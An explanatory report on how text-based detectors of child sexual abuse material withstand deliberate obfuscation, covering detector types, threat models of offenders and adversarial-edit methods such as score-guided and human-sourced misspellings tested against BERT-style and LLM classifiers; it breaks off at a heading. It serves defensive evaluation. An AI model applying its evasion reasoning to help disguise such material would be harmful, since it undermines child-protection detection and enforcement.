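# How Well Text-Based Detectors of Illegal Material Withstand Deliberate Obfuscation

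## What text-based detectors read and what obfuscation does to them

A text-based detector of illegal material is a word list or a trained classifier that checks the words attached to an item, which may be a file's name and folders, the wording of a post or web page, or the terms someone types into a search engine. It does not examine the picture or video. The main target is child sexual abuse material (CSAM), and police forces, online platforms and search companies use these detectors. Offenders write much of the text, though, and an offender who knows about the detector can reword it. Obfuscation means changing a text on purpose so that a detector misses it, and an evader is the person, or the program standing in for a person, who does so. How much obfuscation reduces detection depends largely on how the detector turns text into numbers.

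### Why anyone looks for images through words

An image classifier for CSAM learns from large numbers of labelled images that hardly anyone may lawfully hold. Kale, Portnoff and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper on child safety in AI development, tabulate who may access CSAM and train models on it, mainly under US law. Reporting hotlines and police may do both, the public may do neither, and AI developers may do so only in narrow cases. In England and Wales, possession alone is a crime. Parliament created a defence for authorised testers in 2026, but as Mai, Heine and colleagues (2026) explain in *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI*, it covers tests of whether an AI system can produce CSAM and is not yet in operation. Researchers therefore tend to work with stand-ins such as legal adult nudity, without knowing how well their results carry over to CSAM.

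Platforms can avoid the shortage of training images by matching uploads against known ones. A program such as Microsoft's PhotoDNA converts an image into a compact code, called a hash, and compares it with a database. The hash stays nearly the same when someone crops or resizes the image. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British hotline, reports in *Our Dynamic Lists* that its database holds 3,224,085 hashes. But a hash exists only for an image that someone has already found and assessed, so matching misses new material. *CaseLinker* (2026), a paper on comparing case reports, calls this limit fundamental.

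Text offers a way around both problems. Pereira, Dodhia and colleagues (2020), in *Metadata-Based Detection of Child Sexual Abuse Material*, trained their detector on 1,010,000 real file paths, which they could use because a path is not itself a record of a crime. The detector works equally for photographs, videos and PDFs because it uses only the path. They overstate this when they write that such data carries no legal restrictions. Al-Nabki, Fidalgo and colleagues (2020), in *Short Text Classification Approach to Identify Child Sexual Exploitation Material*, report that no public collection of offenders' file names exists, that gathering them from file-sharing networks is illegal, and that they depended on lists from the Spanish police. Text therefore makes this research possible for a few teams whose partners can supply the data, but outsiders still cannot easily rerun their tests.

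Scanning file names and paths is also fast, since it takes far less computation than analysing pictures. Spanish officers searching a home under a warrant usually lack the time to inspect every file on a computer, and Al-Nabki's group designed their classifier as a first filter for that situation. This filtering also spares officers some exposure to the images. However, a path is indirect evidence, so someone still has to open the flagged file. If a file has only a number for a name and is in the top folder of a disk, its path contains no useful text for a detector to analyse.

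### File paths, posts and searches

A file path lists the folders that contain a file, followed by the file's name, as in /disk2/velmo/trask/zorbex_04.jpg (velmo, trask and zorbex are invented words). Paths are short, and more than 95% of those in the Pereira dataset have fewer than 300 characters. They have hardly any grammar and mix languages, abbreviations, run-together words and numbering. They have some redundancy because a person who sorts a collection names folders as well as files, and one folder name can apply to hundreds of files.

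Lists of terms are a common tool for checking posts, chats and web pages. The IWF supplies its members with a Keywords List of words, phrases and codes that offenders use to disguise and circulate material. Members use it to moderate chats and forums, filter search results and flag suspicious files or domains. The list grew from 453 entries in 2019 to 5,247 in December 2020, according to the IWF's *Keywords list*. A code is added only after an analyst has noticed and checked it, so the list is in effect a record of past obfuscation. Some entries are slang for abuse in one language but mean something different in English, so interpreting a match can require context that the list does not contain.

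A search query is usually the shortest input, and it shows what someone is looking for rather than what they possess. *Deterring Searches for Child Sexual Abuse Material on Google Search* (Umbach, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of trained classifiers supplemented by keyword lists. The system treats a query as CSAM-seeking if it combines something sexually explicit with a reference to a minor. Between August 2024 and January 2025, Google showed its warning for an average of 20 million queries a month, including false positives such as searches by people following a news story.

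The UK regulator Ofcom wants the largest search services to run detectors of this sort. Its *draft consolidated version of search code* recommends that an expert maintain the term list and that the service protect it from unauthorised access, since evaders could use a leaked list to learn which words to avoid. The draft also says that services should not show warnings for terms with no apparent connection to CSAM, which protects ordinary users but deliberately excludes innocent-looking code words.

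### One word, five representations

Suppose that "zorbex" is a banned word, and that an evader writes "zordex" instead.

The simplest detector is an exact word list. The program converts the text to lower case and looks for each listed term. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (2025) describes this procedure for finding image captions that mention children. Changing one letter of a term defeats it, because the program finds only exact matches. Searching inside longer words catches more variants but also causes false alarms. A list containing "zorb" would catch "myzorbex2", but it would also flag every page about zorbing, the sport of rolling downhill in a plastic ball.

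A bag of words is a table of which words occur in a text, with their order thrown away. Pereira and colleagues split each path at its slashes, dashes, colons, underscores and full stops, and keep the 5,000 words that are most frequent in the training data. Each path becomes a row of 5,000 numbers, nearly all of them zero. A word that does occur gets a weight that rises with its rarity, by the formula

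IDF(t) = log((1 + n) / (1 + df(t))) + 1

where n is the number of paths and df(t) the number of paths containing the word t. The program multiplies this by the word's count in the path and then rescales the whole row to a standard length. Take 1,000 paths: if "jpg" occurs in 900 of them its IDF is about 1.1, and if "zorbex" occurs in nine, about 5.6.

"Zordex" is not among the 5,000 words, so the edit removes the "zorbex" feature but leaves the folder names. A logistic regression, one of the standard classifiers for such data, adds up a learned contribution from each word and converts the sum s into a score, 1/(1 + e^−s). Suppose the baseline is −2, "zorbex" contributes 3, "velmo" 1 and "trask" 0.5. The sum is 2.5 and the score 0.92. Without "zorbex", and ignoring the rescaling, the sum is −0.5 and the score 0.38. Whether the detector now misses the file depends on the cut-off its operator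 chose. An exact word list would miss the file unless it also contained the folder names.

Character n-grams are all the runs of n neighbouring characters in a text. The three-letter runs in "zorbex" are zor, orb, rbe and bex. Changing the "b" to a "d" leaves only zor intact. It also creates ord, rde and dex, which occur in harmless words such as "order" and "index" and may lower the score further. The damage depends on the run lengths used. Pereira and colleagues use runs of one to three characters, and nine of the fifteen in "zorbex" survive the edit. Al-Nabki and colleagues use runs of two to five, and only four of fourteen survive. Short runs are more likely to survive, but a run like "or" is weak evidence by itself because it also occurs in many harmless words, such as "for", "work" and "story".

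Fragments can also cause false alarms. A random string such as Q7ZOR41BEX contains both zor and bex, and Al-Nabki's group found that such strings accounted for a significant share of their classifier's errors. To address this, they added a second version of each name, with 1 for every block of letters and 0 for every block of other characters. The random string becomes 10101, which records its switches between letters and digits, while plain "zorbex" becomes 1. They also added a coding by character type, which had helped in their earlier work on picking out names in noisy text: C for a capital, c for a small letter, N for a digit and P for anything else. This turns "zor8ex" into cccNcc. The classifier can then use a digit in the middle of a word as a feature, so an edit that hides the word may still be detectable.

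A character-level neural network learns which patterns matter. The convolutional network in the Pereira study takes the last 300 characters of a path and converts each into 64 learned numbers, using a vocabulary of some 800 characters. Filters slide along the path, each covering three neighbouring characters (a width that follows from the published weight counts), and later layers combine their outputs into one score. Changing the "b" disturbs the three windows that contain it, as with three-letter runs, while the rest of the path reaches the final layers unchanged. Training gives characters with similar roles similar numbers, so a swap that was common in the training data may do less damage than an unfamiliar one.

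A large language model needs no word list and often no special training. It splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and answers a question about the whole passage. The concept-filtering study used one for the same job as its word list, asking whether a caption's image more likely than not contained a child. Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *From Celebrities to Anyone*, gave GPT-4o-mini the text of forum posts, plus a label for any attached picture, and asked whether each post was requesting AI-made sexual imagery of a real person. Changing a letter in "zorbex" changes the tokens too, but the model may still infer the word's meaning from the surrounding sentences, although a two-word search query provides much less context.

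### Scores, thresholds and rare targets

A word list returns a yes or a no. A trained classifier returns a score, usually between 0 and 1, and the operator sets a threshold, the score above which the system flags an item. Three ratios then describe its performance:

- Recall is the share of truly illegal items that the detector flags.
- Precision is the share of flagged items that are truly illegal.
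- The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that the detector flags.

Lowering the threshold raises recall but also increases the number of false alarms. SCL's *Ofcom's Proactive Technology Measures* treats this trade-off as typical of automated moderation. When Pereira and colleagues raised the threshold from 0.5 to 0.85, the false positive rate on harmless Windows paths fell from 3% to 0.5%, but they said only that it was "reasonable to believe" recall would remain good.

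A detector's precision depends on how common illegal items are in the files it scans. With a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%, a detector will have higher precision on a collection of 10,000 files that contains many illegal items than on a collection of the same size that contains few.

| | Seized disk | General file storage |
|---|---|---|
| Illegal files | 3,000 | 10 |
| Hits | 2,700 | 9 |
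| False alarms | 70 | about 100 |
| Precision | 97% | 8% |

Both columns describe the same detector. A detector with recall r and false positive rate f has precision rp / (rp + f(1 − p)) when a share p of the items is illegal. For this detector, correct flags outnumber false alarms only when more than one file in 91 is illegal.

Published precision figures need the same correction. Al-Nabki and colleagues tested their combined name-and-path classifier on 50,000 items, half of them illegal, and measured a precision of 0.98 and a recall of 0.99, with about 2% of the harmless items wrongly flagged. On a disk where one file in a thousand is illegal, those rates would produce 99 hits and roughly 2,000 false alarms per 100,000 files, a precision of about 5%. Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, can mislead even more. Cui, Wu and Zhang checked their language model on 200 random posts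 and found it 95% accurate, but if one post in twenty was a request, a program that always answered "no" would have scored the same. In Ofcom's *annex 7 summary of consultation responses*, the UK's National Crime Agency asks for the right remedy, which is to state the ratio of harmless to illegal content in test datasets.

This arithmetic is central to the dispute over "chat control", the European Union's proposal for scanning private messages. More than 500 scientists warned in an open letter, quoted in TechRadar's *its just smoke and mirrors*, that error rates would be unacceptable across hundreds of millions of users. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection's *EU academic letter response*, answering an earlier letter, replied that critics had predicted the same of PhotoDNA and that the "false positive apocalypse" never came. That is a fair point about matching known images, where a false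 alarm requires two different pictures to have nearly the same hash, but it does not apply to a classifier that guesses from wording. Internet Policy Review's *Chat control proposes one law for two problems* attributes the volume of false alarms to the choice of whom to scan, and says better models, higher thresholds and more reviewers could help. Higher thresholds, however, make evasion easier, because a smaller drop in score is then enough to escape detection.

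Obfuscation itself lowers recall. Evaders disguise illegal items but do not change other people's files, so the detector catches fewer illegal items while its false positive rate stays the same. Precision therefore falls too. An operator who lowers the threshold to recover the lost detections gets more false alarms, and the increase is large where illegal items are rare.

### Accidental noise and deliberate edits

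Text can be damaged by accident, as when people mistype, programs cut long names short, or cameras number their files. This noise is unrelated to the detector and affects holiday photographs as readily as illegal ones. Suppose a path has 60 characters, six of which spell the banned word "zorbex", and accidents change six characters at random. The word still has about a 52% chance of surviving intact, even though a tenth of the path has changed.

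An evader chooses edits with the detector in mind. Someone who suspects that "zorbex" is on a list needs to make only one well-placed edit each time the word appears. A path with that single change might be harder to catch than a path with six changed characters. The number of changed characters therefore does not measure how severe an attack is, and a detector that handles typing errors well may still miss deliberate edits.

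Unlike accidental errors, deliberate obfuscation has to leave a file name readable, because offenders share files and the name tells the recipient what a file contains. Pereira and colleagues argue that an evader therefore wants to change as much as possible while a human reader can still follow the meaning. Many offenders have done this for years. Al-Nabki and colleagues describe offenders who invent their own abbreviations, acronyms and spelling habits to get past detection tools, and these appear in file names from seized disks. A classifier trained on such names has already learned some disguises. But offenders devised them to get past earlier filters and could not have tailored them to a classifier that did not yet exist.

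## Deciding which offender the test should represent

Before testing how well a detector withstands deliberate evasion, a tester must decide what kind of offender the test should represent. The tester records this decision in a threat model, which states what the offender is assumed to know, want and be able to do. Two careful tests of the same detector can produce very different recall figures because the testers assumed different offenders.

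### What a threat model has to specify

Evaders differ in how much they know about the detector. Some offenders have never thought about detectors and give a folder a dull name only because a relative uses the same computer. Others know that software scans for illegal material but not what it looks for. A better-informed evader has seen some of the word list, and the best-informed knows the type of classifier, the features it uses and the weight of each one. Security researchers call it a white-box attack when the evader has the whole model, and a black-box attack when the evader can only submit texts and see the results.

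An evader who knows the detector's weights can hide files more reliably than one who doesn't. Suppose a logistic-regression detector gives the invented path /disk2/velmo/trask/zorbex_04.jpg a score of 0.92, the threshold is 0.5, and the evader may change one word (an edit budget of one). Changing "zorbex" lowers the score to 0.38 and hides the file. Changing "velmo" lowers it only to 0.82 and changing "trask" only to 0.88, so the detector still flags the file. An evader who picks a word at random succeeds one time in three, while one who knows the weights succeeds every time. On paths like this one, the same detector with the same edit budget would therefore have a recall of 67% against uninformed evaders and zero against informed ones.

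A test meant to represent forum users should assume the knowledge of the best-informed member rather than the average one, because one person who understands a detector can write instructions for many who do not. *Uncovering and Overcoming Offender Tactics for Distributing Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Barker, Neufeld and colleagues, 2026) analysed posts that offenders made between 2018 and 2025 on 15 forums on Tor, a network that conceals its users' internet addresses. Nearly all the forums had a section for tutorials, several had hundreds of thousands of registered members, and the researchers saw members discussing published research.

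The threat model also has to state whether the evader sees the detector's verdicts. When police scan a seized disk, its owner learns the result too late to rename anything. A person whose post disappears, or whose search brings up a warning, can try other words within seconds. But as Barker and colleagues explain, file hosts remove material after reports from the public, the police or hotlines as well as after their own checks, so an uploader cannot be sure that the file's name gave it away. Failed attempts can also lead the provider to close the account or inform the police. A tester who simulates retries should state how many the evader gets and what happens after each failure.

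Evaders also differ in what they can change. They choose their own file and folder names but usually leave the parts of a path that the operating system creates. They may have many files to rename, since the average collection in one Australian sample held about 23,000 items. A program can quickly rename that many by a fixed rule, but inventing a separate, readable disguise for each by hand would take weeks. A test that optimises every path individually therefore represents an evader who has suitable software or is willing to spend that time.

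Finally, an evader cannot change the text so much that it no longer serves its purpose. That purpose depends on whether the evader is storing files, sharing them, searching or posting.

| Evader | Who or what must understand the text | Sees verdicts? | What limits the changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stores files | Only the owner | Rarely, before a seizure | Finding a file again |
| Shares files | Recipients | Sometimes, when a host removes a file | Recipients must learn what the file contains |
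| Searches | The search system | Often, through warnings or missing results | The query must still bring up the material |
| Posts | Intended readers, including new ones | Often, through removals and bans | Readers must be able to decode the post |

A police force buying a tool for seized disks should care most about offenders who store files, while a search company should care most about those who search for them. A good result against one type of offender is weak evidence of how well the tool will work against another.

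### The person who only has to find their own files

A private collector needs file names only as a memory aid, and can drop meaningful names altogether because a computer shows thumbnails of pictures and videos. No edit budget describes this behaviour, since nothing in the original name has to survive. The tester should report such files separately, as ones the detector cannot catch, because mixing them into an average would make recall depend on how many the tester happened to include.

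Offenders whom police have caught seldom seem to have gone that far. In *Online child sexual exploitation offenders*, Krone, Smith and colleagues (2017) studied people whom the Australian Federal Police investigated between March 2005 and December 2011 and who were later convicted. Police recorded whether and how 68 of them had concealed their material. Thirty-seven (54%) had not concealed it, 18 (26%) had saved it in an inconspicuously named directory, and five had used a password. Most of the measures were simple, and many of the offenders had limited computer skills.

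Later authors restate the figure for directories as 27% who "changed file or directory names", which is broader than what the police recorded. Someone can put files in a folder with a dull name without renaming the files. The invented path would then be /disk2/misc/zorbex_04.jpg. Without the two folder words, it scores 0.73, and a detector with a threshold of 0.5 still flags it. The Australian figure therefore does not show how many offenders had hidden the words in the file names.

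For *Technical Behaviours of Child Sexual Exploitation Material Offenders*, Steel, Newman and colleagues (2022) wrote to 2,508 people on two US sex offender registries who had a relevant conviction in the previous ten years, and 78 completed an anonymous online survey. Twenty-two of them (28%) said they had mislabelled a directory or storage device to hide CSAM. Asked about mislabelling for any purpose, 26 (33%) said they had done it, against 12% of a comparison group of 254 people from the general public, nearly all of them men. The difference is too large to be explained by chance. But the researchers point out that people may take more precautions after being caught, so the convictions could explain some of the difference.

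The 28% figure is imprecise. With 78 respondents, sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19% to 39%, and the 97% who did not take part might have answered differently. The question also asked whether a person had ever mislabelled a directory or device, so someone who did so once counts the same as someone who disguised an entire collection. The question again did not cover file names.

The survey also asked why people took countermeasures of any kind, including the most common one, deleting their browsing history. Respondents most often agreed that they wanted to reduce anxiety about getting caught (71%), followed by staying anonymous (67%). One respondent described not wanting to alert others and putting images "in folders under different names". Those names have to fool a person glancing at a screen, but the respondent has no particular reason to check whether they would also fool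 software. A simulated evader who searches for the most damaging edit would therefore be a poor model of this respondent.

Many file names on an offender's disk also come from other people. Of the 76 respondents who named a technology, 50 had used peer-to-peer software, which lets people copy files directly from one another's computers. A downloaded file arrives with the name its sharer gave it. In addition, 45% of all respondents said they had chosen where to store material for convenience. A realistic test for seized disks might therefore leave most file names unchanged and disguise only some of the folders.

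Figures for concealment in general vary too widely to show how often offenders disguise names. *An integrative review of historical technology and countermeasure usage trends* (Steel, Newman and colleagues, 2020) covers 33 papers. In US arrest studies, 20% of offenders in 2001 and 19% in 2006 had hidden their collections by technical means. Another study, which counted even simple deletion, found attempts to hide the activity in 80% of police files but only 8% of a clinical sample. In the 2022 survey, 88% had used at least one countermeasure for CSAM. Testers should estimate renaming only from answers to a question about names.

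### The person who needs others to understand

Pereira and colleagues base their file-path experiment on the need to keep file names readable, which comes from sharing files rather than storing them. On a peer-to-peer network, the name is often a file's only description, and people find files by searching for words in it. If a sharer changes "zorbex" to "zordex", people can still read the name, but those who search for the original spelling won't find the file.

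The constraint no longer applies when offenders share the description separately from the file. On the forums that Barker and colleagues studied, offenders uploaded material to ordinary file-hosting services and shared the download links in posts that could describe the contents. Forums advised members to use file names unrelated to the material, and some required it. Some members kept a different naming system on their own devices, which could conflict with the forum's rules, and preferred hosts that let them rename files after uploading.

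A file host that scans names may thus face sharers with as much freedom as a private collector, while police who seize a sharer's own computer may find more informative names for the same files. A test built on legible misspellings would suit a peer-to-peer network but would be too easy for the file host's detector. The forum posts contain rules and advice, so they cannot show what share of members complied, and the researchers analysed them for themes without counting compliance.

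Studies of websites come closer to measuring what people do. *Using file and folder naming and structuring to improve automated detection* (Westlake and Guerra, 2023) traced 162 known images that appeared 7,289 times on 988 dark-web sites, and concluded that the sites' operators put organisation ahead of obfuscation. File and folder names were commonly alphanumeric, but the web pages displaying the images had explicit names. *Crawling the Dark Web* (Guerra, 2023), a master's thesis on 3,640 locations of such images, likewise found that default or explicitly named folders were the most common, though the files in them often had innocuous names.

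Descriptive wording appeared in page or folder names, where visitors needed it, instead of in file names. A detector that reads only file names would miss much of this material, but one that reads whole addresses or page titles would have more information. How much of this pattern was deliberate is less clear, because website software often generates alphanumeric names automatically. On the open web, Guerra and Westlake found that 68% of the images that sites hosted were in folders arranged by year and month, which is convenient for administrators whether or not they are hiding anything. However, they also found that sites that stored images tended to have alphanumeric or disguised names, while sites that displayed them had more explicit ones. Counting every uninformative name as obfuscation would overstate how many operators were trying to evade detection.

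### The person who searches and the person who posts

Someone searching for material cannot invent a code word alone, because the query has to match words that sharers have attached to the material, or the search system has to link the two, for instance by correcting a spelling. If sharers have never written "zordex" and the system does not link it to "zorbex", the new spelling gets past the detector but finds nothing useful. Randomly misspelled queries therefore represent this searcher poorly unless the tester can show that they still work. A replacement that sharers already use is more realistic, and it may look nothing like the original word.

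Searchers do receive feedback. The Finnish organisation Protect Children surveyed people who entered CSAM-related terms into Ahmia, a dark-web search engine, which showed them the survey and links to help in place of results. The survey collected 20,592 responses in 24 languages. Protect Children's *CSAM Perpetrator Research Report* (2026) found that 34% of respondents recalled meeting a warning message while searching for CSAM. Ofcom's *New research to support global efforts to tackle child sexual abuse* (2026) reports that many were indifferent to the messages or ignored them, though a significant number said that a message had made them reflect on or change their behaviour.

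The survey's evidence on evasion is about where people go. Similar shares preferred to search on the dark web (63%) and the open web (61%), and many respondents avoided platforms with age checks or strict sign-up rules and chose ones that let them stay anonymous. A third felt that CSAM had become harder to access. These findings support a threat model in which a searcher who meets a warning moves to another service, but Ofcom gives no figure for how many people reword their query and try again.

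Search data have the same gap. In their review, Steel and colleagues describe a 67% fall in CSAM-related web searches in the year from 2013, when Microsoft and Google began limiting results and showing warnings. They suggest these measures may explain the fall. But the count can include only searches recognised as CSAM-related, so a person who switched to unfamiliar wording would drop out of it just like one who stopped searching.

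A person who posts needs to keep an audience, so a new code word helps only if the intended readers can work it out or learn it somewhere. Someone trying to attract strangers cannot rely on terms that only a few people know. The poster can learn from removals which posts failed. Nineteen per cent of the Protect Children respondents said that a platform had sanctioned or banned them, so failed attempts can have consequences, but the figure covers all kinds of conduct and does not show that wording was the cause.

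Forum users have adapted to automated tools before. One member quoted by Barker and colleagues said the habit of hiding download links began after German journalists used a script to collect and report them. The practice then became standard on such forums. These users changed links rather than words, but they were responding to a particular kind of detector, and the response spread through the forums. A test for this setting should let the evader try again and pass on what worked. That may assume too much about offenders outside the forums, since only nine of the 78 respondents in the 2022 US survey had read message boards about hiding their CSAM activity.

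### Who is missing from the evidence

Most of what researchers know about disguised names comes from people the police caught. Lahtinen, Honkalampi and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Disparities Among Child Sexual Abuse Material Users*, note that most users of CSAM remain undetected. In a 2004 anonymous survey cited in *Variables Influencing the Case Prioritisation of Men Convicted of Internet Child Abuse*, only 6.2% of respondents said the authorities had detected their use. If disguising names helps people escape conviction, samples of convicted offenders will underrepresent those who do it.

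The size of this bias depends on one unknown number. Let q be the share of convicted offenders who disguise names, and let k be their chance of conviction divided by that of offenders who do not. The share s among all offenders is then

s = q / (q + k(1 − q))

In the US survey, q is 28%. If disguising names makes no difference to the chance of conviction (k = 1), the share of all offenders who disguise names is also 28%. If disguise halves the chance of conviction, the share is 44%. If it cuts the chance to a tenth, the share is 80%.

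Nobody has measured k, but the way police find offenders offers some guidance. Government agencies identified 36 of the 68 Australians, and another 14 came to notice by trading material online. Investigators on peer-to-peer networks often compare the hashes of shared files with those of known images, and renaming a file does not change its hash. A dull folder name at home would have done little against either method, which suggests that k is near 1. But people who are careful about names may also be careful to use encryption or browse anonymously, which could keep them out of a convicted sample. The Australian figures also omit any well-disguised folders that police overlooked.

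Anonymous surveys reach people the police have not caught. Of the 2,384 dark-web respondents Lahtinen and colleagues studied, 1,290 reported no charges for sexual offences. Those with charges were more likely to have a history of violence, to have groomed children online and to have had physical contact with children. These differences matter to police, but they do not show which group disguises names more often.

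The Protect Children survey also has a selection problem, because it recruited participants through a text-based detector. Ahmia showed the survey to people who typed terms already known to be related to CSAM. Anyone who used a term missing from the list received no invitation, so the sample is likely to lack the searchers whose wording best evades detection. According to Soloveva's slides on the survey, *CSAM Perpetrator Research Report*, the analysis covers adults who said that they had searched for or viewed CSAM and that they had answered honestly. The website studies have a similar limit, since they began with known images and could not include sites whose material nobody had yet identified.

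The figures from convicted offenders may also be out of date. The Australian investigations began between 2005 and 2011, and the US survey includes convictions from up to ten years before it. The offenders in these two samples were mostly hiding folders from other people or from an officer looking through a computer, before Pereira's and Al-Nabki's groups published their classifiers in 2020. The forum posts and the Protect Children survey are recent, with the survey's fieldwork ending in January 2026, but they do not measure how often people rename files. The 26% and 28% are therefore estimates of how often convicted offenders disguised a folder or device in the past, and a tester has no comparable figure for people who know that a classifier will read their file paths.

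## Making and checking the edited test texts

After choosing a threat model, a tester needs texts that the offender in that model might write. Real disguised file names would be the best material, but few researchers can obtain police data, and a seized name seldom comes with a record of what its owner was trying to do. Testers therefore usually edit texts that the detector already flags. The editing methods come mostly from research on insults, hate speech and spam, where data are easier to get. A CSAM detector's recall under the same edits could be quite different from the recall measured in those fields.

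### Random, aimed and guided edits

The easiest edits to make are random character changes. A program deletes, swaps or replaces characters at random positions in a text. It needs no information about the detector and can produce thousands of texts in seconds. But random changes, like typing errors, often miss the word that reveals that a file is illegal, so tests with only a few changes per text tend to understate the danger. Tests with many changes can overstate it, because no one can read the resulting file path.

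Test edits that are fixed in advance, without regard to the detector, can make it look more robust than it is. In *Evasion Attacks*, Hummel, Skabo and Abusaqer (2026) trained a spam filter that classified 98.75% of test messages correctly, then altered a few spam messages with mild character substitutions, extra spaces and a polite closing phrase. The filter did not reclassify any spam as harmless, and it caught one message that it had originally missed. The researchers warn against treating this as evidence of general robustness. A buyer should be just as careful with a similar demonstration from a supplier.

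A better-informed evader can guess which words look suspicious without seeing the detector. In *Towards Robust Toxic Content Classification* (2020), Kurita, Belova and Anastasopoulos imitated such an evader by training a simple classifier on public comments labelled toxic or harmless and keeping the 50,000 words most strongly associated with toxicity. They scrambled or respelled those words in the test comments and added repeated harmless phrases to dilute the rest. A detector built on the language model BERT caught 91% of the toxic Wikipedia comments before these edits and 60% after. The share of toxic tweets it caught fell from 72% to 34%.

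This method takes little effort if the tester has a labelled public dataset or a word list. For CSAM the tester needs real terms, which organisations such as the IWF supply only to members. The result depends on how well the list matches what the detector has learned. Kurita and colleagues noticed that some obviously toxic words were missing from their list and so went unedited, which understates the danger. A tester who uses the detector's own word list overstates the danger, unless offenders could plausibly have seen the list too.

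Recent language models withstand edits to the key words almost as well as edits to the surrounding words. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SinoGlyphBench*, tested 12 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on Chinese posts in which they had split characters into parts or replaced parts with look-alikes. The models kept 77% of their originally correct verdicts after edits to only the words that decided whether a post was harmful, 82% after edits to only the surrounding words, and 68% after edits to both. The surrounding words probably help a model interpret an altered one, so a test that edits only the key words leaves that help in place.

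Score-guided edits are made by a program that can query the detector. The program alters each word in turn to find which affects the score most, tries a set of replacements for that word and keeps the one that lowers the score furthest. It repeats this with the next most influential word until the score falls below the threshold. For a path of ten words with 20 possible replacements each, the search takes up to about 210 queries. The evader must therefore have the detector, a close copy of it, or access to a service that returns its scores.

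Few offenders can see a detector's scores, so edits guided by those scores usually overstate the danger. Unless the tester sets limits, they also favour changes that destroy a text's meaning along with the evidence. They are still useful because they can expose weaknesses that random edits miss. If the search fails, another edit may still evade the detector, since the program changes one word at a time and never tries most combinations.

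### Spellings that people have written

A tester can instead collect misspellings from the internet. This assumes that evaders copy misspellings already in use, which is reasonable for many forum users. The method requires a large collection of text and a way to recognise different spellings of the same word.

Le, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Perturbations in the Wild*, did this with a program called ANTHRO. They gathered over 18 million sentences from nine collections of comments, tweets and search queries. They then grouped words that sound alike, treating look-alike characters as equivalent. The program finds variants of a word by selecting words from the same group that differ from it by only a few characters. It would link "zorbex" to "zorbbex" if someone had written both. They extracted more than 600,000 human-written variants this way.

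The researchers compared ANTHRO with TextBugger, a program from 2018 that invents typing errors and look-alike substitutions. Of the variants made from about 3,000 offensive words, 56% of ANTHRO's and 7% of TextBugger's appeared in a collection of 34 million news comments. Both programs then edited toxic, hateful and bullying texts, using the detector's scores to choose the edits. The table gives attack success, the share of originally flagged texts that the detector missed after editing, averaged over the three kinds of text. RoBERTa is a successor to BERT. "Cleaned" means that other software first removed accents, converted look-alike characters and corrected spelling.

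| Source of spellings | BERT | RoBERTa | BERT, cleaned | RoBERTa, cleaned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextBugger | 83% | 79% | 69% | 64% |
| ANTHRO | 75% | 85% | 63% | 84% |
| Both combined | 89% | 92% | 83% | 91% |

The success rates the paper highlights, about 83% and 91%, come from the combined version on cleaned text. ANTHRO alone did worse than TextBugger against BERT and better against RoBERTa. One reason is that people often disguise words by changing capitalization, which this version of BERT ignores but RoBERTa does not.

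To compare meaning and naturalness, Le and colleagues showed readers an original text and two edited versions, one from each program. Readers chose which version kept the meaning better and, separately, which looked more like human writing. A score of 0.5 would mean no preference. ANTHRO scored 0.82 for meaning and 0.71 for naturalness with crowd workers, and 0.75 and 0.70 with professional annotators. Each score is based on about 50 comparisons. The scores only compare the two programs, so they do not measure what share of ANTHRO's texts a reader could understand.

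The same researchers tested Google's Perspective API, which scores comments for toxicity, on 200 toxic comments. Its performance fell from 0.95 to 0.82 when they replaced half the words with randomly chosen human-written variants, and to 0.12 when they used score-guided edits from the combined pool. (They call the measure precision, but it appears to be recall, since the sample contained only toxic comments.) Guidance may not account for the whole difference, because the combined pool also included TextBugger's inventions. Even so, "human-written" describes only where the spellings come from, and a test that uses realistic spellings can still assume an unrealistically well-informed evader.

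In *NoisyHate*, Ye, Le and Lee (2023) used ANTHRO's variants to build a fixed test set. They took toxic comments, used a BERT model to find the most influential word in each, and replaced only that word, which gave 2,120 altered comments. They dropped those where crowd workers failed to locate the altered word, leaving 1,707. Of these, they kept the 1,339 that workers rated as good substitutes. At a threshold of 0.5, Perspective flagged 81% of the clean comments and 67% of the altered ones.

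RoBERTa had the highest recall on the clean comments, at 92%, and Perspective had the lowest. On the comments altered with misspellings, Perspective had the highest recall, BERT came second with 56%, and RoBERTa came last, so a buyer who chose by the clean results would have picked the model that performed worst on misspelled words.

Both studies are now mainly of historical interest because BERT and RoBERTa are years behind current models, and services change. Ye and colleagues resubmitted to Perspective four altered comments from papers published between 2017 and 2019. The alterations had originally lowered the comments' scores to between 0.07 and 0.27, but in 2022 the same altered comments scored between 0.55 and 0.88. Robustness results should therefore include the date and model version, and testers should repeat the tests after every update.

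More recent work on human-written disguises comes mostly from East Asia. Guo, He and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Pronunciation*, collected 500 real posts from RedNote, a Chinese social network, in which writers had replaced words with similar-sounding ones. Half the posts were offensive and half were harmless jokes or typing errors. GPT-4o caught 44% of the offensive posts and wrongly flagged six of the 250 harmless ones. The model o3-mini had the highest F1, a score that combines precision and recall, at 0.672, but flagging all 500 posts would score 0.667. F1 is therefore less informative here than the separate rates, which show that o3-mini caught 54% of the offensive posts and wrongly flagged 8% of the harmless ones.

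These posts are more realistic than any that a program could make, but they have no undisguised versions to compare them with, so low recall may reflect posts that were hard to judge in any spelling. Posts still on the site had presumably also survived its moderation, so the sample may contain unusually successful disguises and overstate the danger. A collection of past spellings can also understate the danger, because it lacks whatever evaders invent next. ANTHRO is especially limited because a new code word that neither sounds nor looks like the old one never enters its groups.

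In *Obfuscation Rules for Detecting and Detoxifying Korean Toxicity*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) studied disguised Korean reviews on travel and map sites, wrote rules that reproduce the patterns, and applied two to four classes of edit to each text. A multilingual detector that they had trained on ordinary text scored an F1 of 95 out of 100 before the edits and 54 after them, which is close to chance. Although the edited texts combined several classes of edit, language models asked to restore them recovered more of the original characters than they did from 144 real disguised reviews. This test measured only restoration, so it doesn't show whether detectors would also do worse on real disguises.

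Current models seem to withstand edits better, at least when the edits are unguided. In the 2026 tests by Wang and colleagues, the share of harmful posts that the 12 models missed rose by 6.1 percentage points. These studies differ too much in their languages, edits and tasks to measure progress. They also all used sentences, while a file path contains only a few words of context.

### Rewrites by a language model

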